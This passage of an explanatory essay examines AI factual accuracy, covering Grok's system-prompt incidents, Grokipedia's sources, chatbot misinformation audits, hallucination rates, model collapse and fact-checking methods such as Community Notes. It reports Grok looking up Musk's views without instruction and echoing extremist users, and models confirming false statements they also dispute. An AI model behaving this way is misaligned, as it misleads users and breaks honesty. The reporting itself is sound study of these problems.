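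Musk said at a conference that September that Grok would take a source such as a Wikipedia article, work out what was true, partly true, false or missing, and write a corrected version. Rewriting at that scale is feasible, since programs have already rephrased trillions of tokens of web text for Arcee's model.

Grok learned what it knows from the same web it would be correcting. It could fix an article that contradicts hundreds of better ones. But if the guidebooks and the plaque all give 1912 for the bridge, Grok would probably change the 1911 in the granddaughter's forum post to 1912. A model trained only on the rewritten text would then have no trace of the right year, while a model trained on the original post would give 1911 at least some probability.

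xAI's case for intervening is that the existing sources are already biased, so leaving them alone is not neutral. There is some evidence for this. In *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (2024), written for the conservative Manhattan Institute, David Rozado found that Wikipedia articles tended to mention right-of-centre public figures with somewhat more negative sentiment than left-of-centre ones. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked about 10,000 Americans to judge 24 language models' answers to political questions, and even Democrats often perceived a left-leaning slant.

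Neither result shows that the sources get facts wrong. An article can be negative because of what a politician did, and people may see a slant in an accurate answer. Westwood and colleagues' respondents also rated xAI's own models among the most left-leaning, so a company may not be able to remove a slant its owner dislikes.

### Changes to Grok's instructions

A company needs months to rewrite a corpus but only minutes to change a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. Several changes to Grok's system prompt became public in 2025.

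In February users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that mention Musk or Trump spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it. In May Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change, then began publishing Grok's system prompts so that outsiders could inspect them.

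In early July, xAI added lines to Grok's published prompts telling it to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well supported. Within days Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the line about political incorrectness, but later blamed a separate set of older instructions, which had been active for 16 hours. They had told Grok to be blunt and to match the tone of the posts it was answering, so it echoed extremist users. xAI said it had identified the cause by experimenting with the wording. Because the prompts were public, outsiders could see that they had changed just before the incident, but could not test which instructions were responsible.

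To measure subtler changes, Thompson and colleagues at the New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under successive versions of its instructions (*How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image*, 2025). By 11 July its answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues. In one public exchange, Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised a fix, and the next day Grok named low birth rates instead.

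Grok could also follow its owner's views without being instructed to. That July the programmer Simon Willison asked Grok 4 which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and it searched X for Musk's posts before answering. He found no instruction to do this in its system prompt. xAI said the model had reasoned that, as the company's product, it should find out what xAI or Musk thought. The company then added an instruction to reach conclusions independently of both. A published system prompt is therefore useful to outsiders, but it doesn't show everything an owner has taught a model, intentionally or not.

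### Grokipedia

xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. English Wikipedia had about seven million. Volunteers settle disputes on Wikipedia by arguing over sources in public. On Grokipedia readers can suggest corrections, but Grok decides whether to make them.

Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) compared almost all of Grokipedia with Wikipedia in *What did Elon change?* Many articles carried a notice saying they were adapted from Wikipedia, and much of the rest closely resembled it. Articles about elected officials and controversial subjects differed more from Wikipedia than others did. Among articles without the notice, Grokipedia's were 3.2 times as likely as Wikipedia's to cite a source that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable, and 13 times as likely to cite one they have blacklisted. Grokipedia cited Stormfront,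 a neo-Nazi forum, 42 times and the conspiracy site Infowars 34 times.

Wikipedia's editors made those ratings, so xAI could object that the comparison relies on judgments xAI disputes. But Grokipedia also cited more low-quality sources when outside researchers did the rating. A fairer objection is that Grokipedia's articles are much longer, so each one has more chances to include a bad source. Citing a low-rated site can also be appropriate, for example citing Stormfront in an article about Stormfront.

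Yasseri and Mohammadi also found that Grokipedia's articles were longer than Wikipedia's on the same subjects and had fewer references per word. Where Grokipedia's version differed most from Wikipedia's, the news sources it cited were further to the right on average. One would expect this whether xAI was correcting a left-wing bias or introducing a right-wing one. Telling which would require checking the disputed statements themselves.

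Grokipedia's errors can reach people who never use Grok. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that ChatGPT had cited the site nine times in answers to more than a dozen questions, mostly on obscure subjects.

### How other developers write their rules

OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents describing how their models should behave. These documents explain how a model should treat a claim depending on how settled it is, but they don't list approved facts.

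The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models to state clearly what the evidence supports on factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, and to avoid false neutrality. Models can also answer moral questions on which nearly everyone in the world agrees. Where views differ across cultures, models should describe the significant positions and give each one attention in proportion to its support and the quality of its evidence.

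The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 is similar in many ways. Claude should say plainly that the Earth is round, but offer balanced information where informed people disagree because of differing values or ambiguous evidence. By default, it should not volunteer its opinions on divisive political topics. But the constitution gives less weight to authority, and holds that seeking the truth can require disagreeing with experts. The Chinese standard, by contrast, defines accuracy partly by agreement with the mainstream.

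A model that defers to expert consensus will repeat the experts' mistakes until they correct them. If a model is instead allowed to disagree, it may occasionally be right before the experts are, but it may also reason its way to a false theory, and a user without specialist knowledge can't tell which has happened.

Both companies rely on the model's own judgment of whether a question is settled, and that judgment comes from its corpus and its raters. If every guidebook gives 1912 as the bridge's date, a model that follows either document will state 1912 plainly, without false balance. The rules are most useful where the model has already learned from good evidence but might otherwise leave it out in favor of an answer the user would like.

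### Accountability and shared errors

The best argument for giving someone the decision is that other people can then hold that person or company responsible. When Grok's instructions went wrong, journalists knew whom to ask, and xAI could remove a sentence within hours. No one can correct a misconception this way if the model absorbed it from 50,000 web pages. A law can add penalties and a right of reply, as the American contracts do when they give a vendor time to correct a fault. Companies already choose filters and raters, so human judgment is involved even when no authority is named, but it is then harder to find out whose judgment it was.

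The opposing argument is that a single authority's mistakes are harder to notice. Suppose five companies each give the wrong answer to 5% of factual questions, and their mistakes are independent. An average user gets a wrong answer 5% of the time, the same as if all five followed one authority with that error rate. But when one company is wrong, a second will be right 95% of the time, so a user who asks both will usually notice the disagreement. If both follow a single authority, they give the same wrong answer, and comparing them doesn't expose the mistake.

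In practice, the companies train on many of the same crawls and select text in similar ways, so their mistakes are not independent. Having several companies therefore provides less protection than calculated, though still more than one shared set of answers would.

An authority is least trustworthy on claims about itself. The February instruction protected Musk and Trump from unfavourable sources, and the Chinese standard protects the national image. An American agency that tests models for truthfulness may have to judge their output about its own government's policies. Accountability then depends on whether outsiders can see the decision. Outsiders could read the line about politically incorrect claims because xAI had published its prompts. If a developer instead deleted unfavourable sources from its training corpus, it would not have to disclose the deletion in a published prompt or on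 the EU's form.

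## How often do models repeat falsehoods, and what happens when their text returns to the web?

Rules about truthfulness matter only if they change the answers models give. Published error rates for those answers range from almost zero to nearly half, mostly because testers ask different questions and count different things as errors.

### False claims in the news

NewsGuard, which ran the best-known audit of the Pravda network's claims, regularly tests chatbots on false claims in the news. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated such claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Between the two audits, developers had given chatbots access to the web and made them answer more questions, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). In 2024 the chatbots declined to answer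 31% of the time, and in 2025 they never did. If every other response either repeated or debunked the claim, the full results were:

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| False share of the answers given | 26% | 35% |

The chatbots therefore debunked more claims as well as repeating more. Among the questions they answered, the error rate rose from 26% to 35%, which is far from double. NewsGuard blames the unreliable pages that chatbots find when they search. The rate may also have risen because the questions the chatbots used to decline were the hardest ones. The audits use whatever false claims are circulating at the time, so comparing them cannot distinguish between these explanations.

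NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims just over 28% of the time in January 2026. The average was 35% in August 2025, when Claude's rate was 10% and Gemini's was 17%, according to the technology site The Decoder. The choice of chatbot therefore mattered more than the date. The drop in the average is weak evidence of improvement because the January audit used only ten claims, so a single claim that every chatbot repeated would add ten percentage points.

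NewsGuard's audits include requests from people trying to produce misinformation, but the test it ran with NPR in July 2026 did not. Huo explains that researchers asked six chatbots two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. One question was neutral, and the other assumed the story was true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time.

The scoring was strict, counting an answer as a debunk only if it opened by correcting the user, assessed the story or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. Meta's chatbot failed on a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France. It credited the story to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. Google objected that some answers marked as failures had given useful context,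 and that people rarely ask such questions. That is a good reason not to treat the result as an everyday error rate, though someone who has just seen one of these stories might well ask about it.

### Ordinary questions

The largest study of ordinary news questions is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries took part. In May and June 2025, they put 30 real audience questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists graded 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

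Only 20% of the answers had a significant problem with accuracy. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and included links to pages that didn't support the chatbot's claims. Gemini raised the average, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other chatbots.

Even excluding sourcing problems, the failure rate depended heavily on the question. Only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 47% of answers about how many people had died in an earthquake in Myanmar. The death toll kept changing, so a chatbot that relied on a week-old page could give a figure that was correct when published but had since become outdated.

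The broadcasters have an interest in the results, since they want more control over how AI companies use their journalism. Each question also told the chatbot to use that broadcaster's material where possible, which may have led to more sourcing errors than usual. But the share of BBC answers with significant problems fell to 37%, from 51% in a similar test the BBC ran some months earlier. The full study still seems to be the latest of its kind. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted its figures in July 2026, more than a year after the chatbots answered the questions.

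A newer test found at least one factual error in about 30% of answers to news questions, according to Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*. The company graded the answers with AI judges, which it had adjusted until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. Counting every answer that contains an error makes long answers look worse. If an answer contains 15 claims and each has a 2.4% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 30% of answers will contain an error. The same chatbot could therefore have an error rate of 2.4% or 30%, depending on whether testers count claims or answers.

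The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Some were simple, and others concerned contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, says that no chatbot repeated the main piece of misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. The chatbots more often gave an old policy as the current one, or applied a rule from one part of the United Kingdom to the whole country. Such errors can arise without anyone spreading a falsehood, because the source may be a page that was accurate when written but is now out of date, or one that is accurate about a different place.

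### After a fact-checker publishes a correction

The charity's staff got worse results when they asked about fake images and false claims that were already circulating. Full Fact (2026) recorded 39 major errors over five months, some before it published an article on the subject and some after. ChatGPT, Grok and two versions of Gemini described an AI-generated picture of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission as real, and both versions of Gemini still did so after the correction came out. Grok continued to describe a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as genuine.

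In other cases, models treated true information as false. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeatedly labeled real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, when only the caption was false. Grok first attributed an invented remark about Britain to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. When staff tested it after publishing their article, it answered that Mamdani was not the mayor.

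A correction can help a chatbot only if the chatbot finds it and matches it to the user's picture. This is probably harder with an image than with a written claim, since the user may not type any words that match the correction. Full Fact chose material that was already misleading people, so its error count does not measure how often chatbots are wrong in general.

### Knowing and guessing

Chatbots that search the web can find the answer or be misled by what they find. To measure what models have learned in training, the testing company Artificial Analysis asks them difficult questions in six fields, including law and health. It calculates a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right:

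hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

A model that guesses instead of declining to answer has a hallucination rate close to 100%, however many questions it gets right. Artificial Analysis also reports a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. In its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, 68%, but its net score was 46, so it must have got about 22% wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, so it answered about 59% correctly and fewer than 5% incorrectly. Carbon seems to have less factual knowledge, but someone who believed every answer would be misled far less often by Carbon than by Fable.

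A low hallucination rate does not require much knowledge. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. It presumably declined nearly every question it could not answer correctly.

The best accuracy on the first version of the test, a fixed set of questions, rose during 2026. Artificial Analysis reported 56% when Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the newest models, 57% when it had added GPT-5.5, and 67% by the time it had added GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. Models have also begun to guess less. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy.

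In October the company removed questions that had become too easy, so scores on the new version are mostly lower and can't be compared with earlier ones. The company keeps some questions private. On the new version, 86 models scored almost the same on public and private questions, with an average difference of 0.2 points, so memorising the published questions probably doesn't explain why models did well.

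### Chatbots as a default source of facts

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, expects this improvement to continue. *Arvind Narayanan says chatbots could become a ‘truth oracle’* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) summarises a talk he gave to journalists and researchers. He argues that companies are making chatbots more reliable by combining models with tools that search the web, retrieve documents and analyse data, and that many common errors will become rarer. He suggests that his young children may never experience hallucinations as adults do now, and that within a decade people could settle "virtually all" straightforward factual questions, such as who is running for office, by asking a chatbot. Journalists would then spend more of their time on contested questions and storytelling.

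Narayanan does not consider this outcome inevitable or necessarily desirable. He compares it to the way many people came to treat Wikipedia, once distrusted, as authoritative. But Wikipedia's readers can look up who changed an article and which source the editor cited, while a chatbot's users usually cannot find out why the model learned one date and not another. Narayanan wants journalists to have a say in how AI companies design their systems, perhaps through something like Meta's Oversight Board.

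A survey that Abu-Fadel cites found that 10% of Americans treat chatbots as a "truth oracle", and BBC research that the EBU cites found that just over a third of British adults completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links, according to Reeves (2026) in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*.

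People found false information from a chatbot more credible when the chatbot was more conversational, according to an experiment described in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026). Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people that they were testing a new health assistant. The assistant then gave them false information, including a claim that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer.

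Liao and Sundar also tested ways to get people to check. Some participants saw a small warning icon, some had to click a verification button before going on, some could choose whether to click it, and the rest had no way to check. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button. Nearly half of those given the choice clicked it, and they may have been more sceptical to begin with, so checking may not account for all of the difference. The warning icon did not reduce trust, which is discouraging because companies often put a similar notice under the chat box.

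Users may not notice when a chatbot disagrees with them, and chatbots often don't disagree with false statements at all. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5, in five languages, using false statements made from exam questions with wrong answers. In some prompts, a student or a professor mentioned a false statement while asking for reading on the subject. The models challenged the statement in 65.3% of their responses to these prompts.

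The models pushed back more often when asked directly whether a statement was true, so they did not always lack the knowledge. They pushed back less when the user attributed the statement to a textbook rather than a friend. In 29.4% of all responses to the requests for reading, the model both disagreed with the statement and praised or confirmed it, usually with the praise first. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this 60.1% of the time. A separate study with 300 people suggested that these mixed responses may fail to correct a false belief. A tester who counts any disagreement as a success would therefore overestimate how well a chatbot corrects its users.

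If chatbots become more reliable, people could end up with fewer false beliefs even if they check less. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 20% of the time and users check a quarter of its answers. If checking always catches the error, users end up believing a false answer 15% of the time. If the chatbot's error rate then falls to 4% and everyone stops checking, users believe a false answer only 4% of the time. But nobody catches the remaining errors, so people are more likely to copy them into new web pages.

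### How much of the web machines write

Those new pages can enter the next crawl and become training text for later models. For the bridge with the wrong date on its plaque, suppose 20 pages give the true year, 1911, and 80 give 1912. If bloggers use a chatbot to write 100 more pages about the bridge and it gives 1912 every time, the share of pages with the true date falls from 20% to 10%. New pages can also reach chatbots much faster through web search, within a day in the case of the journalist's hot-dog ranking.

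Estimates of how much of the web machines write depend on software that tries to recognise their text. In 2025 the marketing firm Graphite classified 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl's archive. It labelled about half of those published from late 2024 onwards as mostly machine-written, and the share had stopped rising quickly by then. The software wrongly flagged 4.2% of articles from before ChatGPT's release and missed 0.6% of articles that Graphite had generated itself. Correcting for both errors gives:

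(50 − 4.2) / (100 − 4.2 − 0.6) = 48%

The software may do worse on text from other models or text that a person has edited. Many newspapers also block Common Crawl's crawler, which would make the machine-written share of the archive higher than that of the web as a whole. Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools, found some machine-written text on 74% of 900,000 new English-language pages from April 2025, but only 2.5% were entirely machine-written. The 74% is compatible with Graphite's figure because Ahrefs counted pages with any machine-written text, while Graphite counted articles that were mostly machine-written.

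Machine-written pages can be accurate, and many get few readers. Graphite found that only about 14% of the articles in Google's search results were machine-written. But machines produce a growing share of what fact-checkers review. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated false content now makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks.

### Model collapse

If each new model learned only from the previous model's text, the range of what the models could write would shrink, which researchers call model collapse. A simple example uses numbers instead of text. It starts with a normal distribution, or bell curve, whose variance (a measure of how spread out the values are) is σ². We draw 100 values from it, fit a new bell curve to them, draw 100 values from the new curve, and repeat.

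The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the 100 values from their own mean. Those values are always at least as close to their own mean as to the true one, so the fitted variance comes out slightly too small on average:

expected variance after one round = σ² × (1 − 1/100) = 0.99σ²

Each round reduces the expected variance by another 1%, so after 100 rounds it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original. A typical run ends lower, at about 13%, because a few runs that stay wide pull up the average. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance would keep the average at its original level, but the variance in a typical run would still shrink to about 36%.

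The centre of the curve also moves. After 100 rounds, it is typically about 0.8 of the original standard deviation (the square root of the variance) from where it started. The last curve is therefore usually too narrow and in the wrong place.

With text, rare claims disappear first. Suppose that only 2 of 100 pages give the bridge's true date, and a model writes 100 new pages, each with a 2% chance of giving that date. There is a 13% chance that none of the new pages gives it, and a model trained only on those pages could not learn it. If 20 of the original pages gave the true date, repeated copying would eventually leave only one date, with a 20% chance that it was the true one. Chatbots usually favour the most probable answer, though, so in practice the true date could vanish in the first round.

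Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed collapse in a real language model in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small Meta model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement for the whole training text, trained the next model on that, and repeated this. The first text was about medieval church architecture, but by the ninth generation the model was writing about jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

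### Keeping the original data

Developers can keep the original text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that new text normally adds to the old. They trained small language models on children's stories and found that results got worse when machine-written stories replaced the originals, but not when they kept both.

The bell curve shows why. Suppose the original 100 values stay in the data and each round adds 100 more. The new values make up a smaller share of the total each time, so the expected variance falls by only 1/k² percent in round k, which is 1% in the first round, 0.25% in the second and 0.11% in the third. Even if the process continued forever, the expected variance would never drop below 98.4% of the original.

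The web partly resembles this second case, since developers still train on old crawls. But there may be little older human writing about a recent event.

Later work suggests that the kind of machine-written text matters. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that if even 1% of the training data is synthetic and differs systematically from real data, adding more data of the same mix can eventually stop helping. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models. When a third of the text was web pages rephrased by a model, the largest training runs reached the same quality of prediction five to ten times faster than with ordinary web text alone. Textbook-style passages a model wrote from scratch gave worse results and showed some signs of collapse. The study tested only one round of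 training on machine-written text, so it doesn't show what would happen over many generations.

These experiments mostly measure how well a model predicts text, so a model could do well on them and still give the wrong date for the bridge. The argument for keeping old data also depends on each model reproducing the proportions it learned. If the original 100 pages stay in the corpus and each round adds 100 machine-written pages that all give 1912, the true date's share falls from 20% to 2% after nine rounds. The 20 correct pages remain, but a developer who wanted to give them more weight would first have to identify them.

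## Can machines or crowds check facts at the scale of the web?

Finding the correct pages in a corpus requires checking their claims. People can't check roughly 560 billion claims by hand, so the main proposals rely on language models, statistics about which sites get their facts right, or large groups of volunteers.

### How a model checks a claim

An automatic fact-checker first splits a text into claims that each make sense alone. "It opened in 1912 and was the region's first iron bridge" becomes two claims, one about the opening date and one about being the region's first iron bridge, each naming the bridge instead of using "it". The fact-checker then searches for evidence on each claim. Finally, a language model compares the claim with the evidence and labels it supported, refuted or impossible to settle.

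In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested how well six models do the last step. They started with 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media, such as whether people have to pay for an ambulance. Language models answered each question twice, and another model split the 170 answers into 1,913 usable claims, about 11 per answer.

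For each claim, a program searched the web and kept up to ten pages from a list of 1,397 approved domains. Niwa and colleagues approved a domain if another institution had already vetted it. The list included government sites, members of Japan's newspaper association, listed companies and sites that Japanese Wikipedia cites repeatedly. The researchers left out two fact-checking sites because a model could have copied the verdicts published there.

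Three professional annotators then labelled every claim:

| Label | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Supported | 48.6% |
| Refuted | 13.1% |
| Not enough information | 29.2% |
| Impossible to evaluate, such as an opinion | 9.1% |

The annotators had an average of nine pages per claim and still could not settle 29.2% of the claims. The work cost about $7.50 per claim and took about nine minutes, counting all three people. Two other people later relabelled 50 of the claims, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them. But these two received the passages the annotators had picked out, so the 94% measures how often people agreed when reading the same evidence, not whether a second search would have led to the same verdict.

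The models had to choose among the first three labels. Niwa and colleagues scored the models with macro-F1, which gives each label equal weight, so a model can't do well by answering "supported" every time. Random guessing would score 0.313. In the results below, the models also had the date when the evidence was collected.

| Evidence given to the model | Four small open models | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
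|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42–0.49 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| The deciding passage | 0.67–0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| A long extract from the right page | 0.58–0.68 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Extracts from up to ten pages | 0.52–0.62 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

When given a long extract from the right page, Sonnet 5 matched the annotators' label for 74.6% of the claims, compared with 53.5% for always answering "supported". It was less accurate on claims that directly answered the user's question (67.0%) than on supplementary ones (77.0%).

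When the small models could read the whole answer that a claim came from, they also tended to mistake that answer for evidence supporting the claim. One of them labelled 54% of claims as supported when it had only the claim and the deciding passage, and 93% when it also had the question and answer. The two commercial models were much less affected.

The best checkers may do better than these results suggest, since GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025. But the test was easier than real fact-checking in one respect, because the ten extracts always included the deciding passage if the annotators had found one.

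### Cost and false alarms

If a model could check a claim for a tenth of a cent, checking 560 billion claims would cost about $560 million. That price is an assumption, but if it is roughly right, cost alone need not rule out the idea. Human annotators, at $7.50 per claim, would cost $4.2 trillion. A company could also check only the answers its chatbot gives. With 11 claims per answer, the model would cost about a cent per answer at the same assumed price.

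Accuracy is a bigger problem. Suppose that 5% of the claims in the corpus are false, and that the checker is right 95% of the time on both true and false claims. It would sort the corpus like this:

| | Flagged as false | Passed as true |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 26.6 billion | 1.4 billion |
| True claims | 26.6 billion | 505.4 billion |

Suppose 5% of claims are false and a checker is right 95% of the time, on true and false claims alike. Half of the claims it flags as false would be true, because there are 19 times as many true claims as false ones and it wrongly flags 5% of them. If it were right only 75% of the time, about six in seven flagged claims would be true.

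A developer might still accept the 95% checker, because text is plentiful and deleting everything it flagged would cut the share of false claims from 5% to about 0.3% while losing only 5% of the true ones. However, a model is most likely to reject true claims that are rare or contradict what most pages say, so the lost 5% would not be a random sample. The forum post that dates the bridge to 1911 makes a claim of both kinds.

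As with raters, a second check helps if the two checkers make different mistakes. Suppose another checker, also right 95% of the time, reviewed only the flagged claims and its errors were independent of the first checker's. Then 95% of the claims that both flagged would be false.

### When the checker learned from the same web

A fact-checking model has learned from the web it is checking, so it may share the mistakes it is supposed to catch. Musk's plan to have Grok rewrite its training text has the same problem.

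One answer is to make the checker rely on evidence instead of memory. In Niwa and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1's score rose from 0.56 to 0.78 when it was given the deciding passage, which suggests that models can use information they had not learned or had not recalled. But the passage doesn't help if its author got the fact from the same mistaken source, as the guidebooks did from the plaque. A newspaper report from the day of the opening would be independent evidence.

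Calculation avoids this problem for the claims it can check. A program can multiply 1,241 by 123 without relying on any web page. It can also check whether claims contradict each other. If the town's accounts record tolls from the bridge in November 1911, for example, the bridge can't have opened in 1912. This works well for arithmetic, computer code and some dates, but numbers settle few claims about people or politics.

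Developers can also test a checker on events that happen after its training ends. They could record its verdicts on claims such as "the council will approve the repairs by June", then score them in July. The checker can't have learned the outcomes from its training data, so a good score would be evidence that it forecasts well. It may still get past facts wrong, such as the date an old bridge was built.

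A checker trained on expert ratings still depends on other people's judgments. *TRACE* (Chandra, El Filali and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to score the reliability of web text from 0.1 to 1. The researchers started with source ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check (weighted 40%), Ad Fontes Media (35%) and NewsGuard (25%). Most of the articles had high scores, so they made less reliable ones by damaging the text.

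An article from a source rated 0.9 got a new score of 0.45 if a program had altered its numbers and about 0.77 if it had misspelled common words. The researchers set these penalties by asking three language models how much of the original information survived. The finished model's scores differed from labels made this way by about 0.1 on average. That shows the model learned to imitate the rating services and the penalties, but nobody had checked the individual claims.

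### Scoring sites by their facts

In 2015 a team at Google tried to measure a site's accuracy directly. The method of Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, depends on two ideas: a site is reliable if its facts are correct, and a fact is probably correct if reliable sites state it. Each idea needs the other, so the program estimates both together:

1. Programs extract simple facts from pages, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA".
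2. Every site starts with the same assumed accuracy, for example 80%.
3. The program calculates how probable each stated fact is, given which sites state it.
4. It resets each site's accuracy to the average probability of the site's facts.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the numbers settle.

In the third step, more accurate sites have more influence. If a site has accuracy A and a question has n possible wrong answers, the site multiplies the odds of the answer it gives by:

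n × A / (1 − A)

Suppose an archive that is right 95% of the time dates the bridge to 1911, and two tourist sites that are each right half the time date it to 1912. If there are ten possible wrong answers, the archive multiplies the odds for its date by 190, and each tourist site multiplies the odds for its date by 10. The odds are then 190 for 1911 against 10 × 10 = 100 for 1912. After allowing for the nine dates that no site gives, 1911 has a probability of 64%, so the archive outweighs the two tourist sites.

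If a third tourist site copies its date from the second, the program counts it as an independent source. This raises the odds for 1912 to 1,000, and the probability of 1911 falls to 16%. In the next step, the archive's accuracy score drops because its date now has a low probability, while the tourist sites' scores rise. The copied error can therefore affect how much weight the program gives these sites on other subjects.

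Dong and colleagues knew about this weakness. Methods for detecting copying existed, but the researchers described running them on billions of web sources as an open problem.

The method did solve another problem, which was that the extraction programs made far more mistakes than the pages did. In one example, four pages gave Obama's nationality as American, two gave it as Kenyan and two did not mention it. Five extraction programs read these pages and produced 12 results for each country. The method also estimates how reliable each extraction program is, so it can discount the bad results without counting them against the pages.

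The team used the method on 2.8 billion extracted facts and scored 119 million web pages. They then checked ten facts by hand from each of 100 sites that scored above 0.9, and judged 85 of the sites trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank (Google's link score) above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. But 14 of 15 celebrity gossip sites ranked in the top 15% by PageRank, and all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. This is some of the best evidence that a program can separate accuracy from popularity, unlike the link scores used to choose pages for a crawl.

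The method covers only part of what a page says. The extraction programs looked for simple facts such as birthplaces, not explanations or arguments, and on more than a billion pages they found only one fact each. Some sites earned high scores with trivial facts, for example that the films on a Hindi film site are in Hindi.

Results improved when the team set the starting scores using Freebase, a public database of facts, instead of giving every site 80%. Freebase also supplied most of the ground truth for testing. If a page's answer differed from the one in Freebase, the team counted the page as wrong, so the people who filled the database had already decided many of the answers.

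### Why a Community Note needs support from both sides

Crowd methods leave the judgment to volunteers instead of the paid raters who shape a model's answers. The largest is Community Notes, which began in 2021 on the social network now called X. Volunteers write short notes, usually with links to sources, on posts they consider misleading. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Meta, TikTok and Google have adopted similar systems, according to *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), some of whose authors work on Community Notes at X.

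A simple majority would let the larger political camp decide which notes appear. X's program instead predicts every rating with this formula:

rating = mean + rater term + note term + (rater factor × note factor)

The mean is the average across all ratings. The rater term is higher for people who rate generously. The two factors are the rater's and the note's positions on a line that the program works out from past ratings, without asking anyone about politics. As *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains, their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side of the midpoint and negative when they are on opposite sides. The line closely follows the political left and right, according to Li and Bakker's *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026).

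The note term is what remains after the program accounts for raters' generosity and shared viewpoint, and it determines whether the public sees the note. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), a note appears if its term is at least 0.40, counts as not helpful at −0.08 or below, and otherwise waits for more ratings.

The program picks the values that best fit the ratings, but it adds a penalty for large values. The penalty on note terms (0.15) is five times that on factors (0.03), so the program prefers to explain support by viewpoint when it can. Suppose the mean is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and half of them have a factor of −0.5 and half 0.5. With those numbers fixed, the formula gives:

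| Ratings | Note term |
|---|---|
| Both sides rate the note helpful | 0.43 |
| One side rates it helpful and the other does not rate it | 0.21 |
| One side rates it helpful and the other not helpful | 0 |

Only the first note appears. The result in the second case would stay at 0.21 whether 50 or 5,000 people on that side supported the note.

This rule protects well against errors that only one side makes, but not at all against errors that both sides share. If someone posted that the bridge opened in 1911, a note giving 1912 and linking to a guidebook could easily win support from left and right. The raters also judge helpfulness, which includes clarity and tone as well as accuracy.

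### Speed, coverage and accuracy

Community Notes often arrive after most people have read the post. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Crowd*, examined 30,791 English-language notes on health. The first note typically appeared 10.4 hours after the post, and the first verdict on it, if there was one, took another 7.2 hours. Of all the notes, 87.9% never got a verdict.

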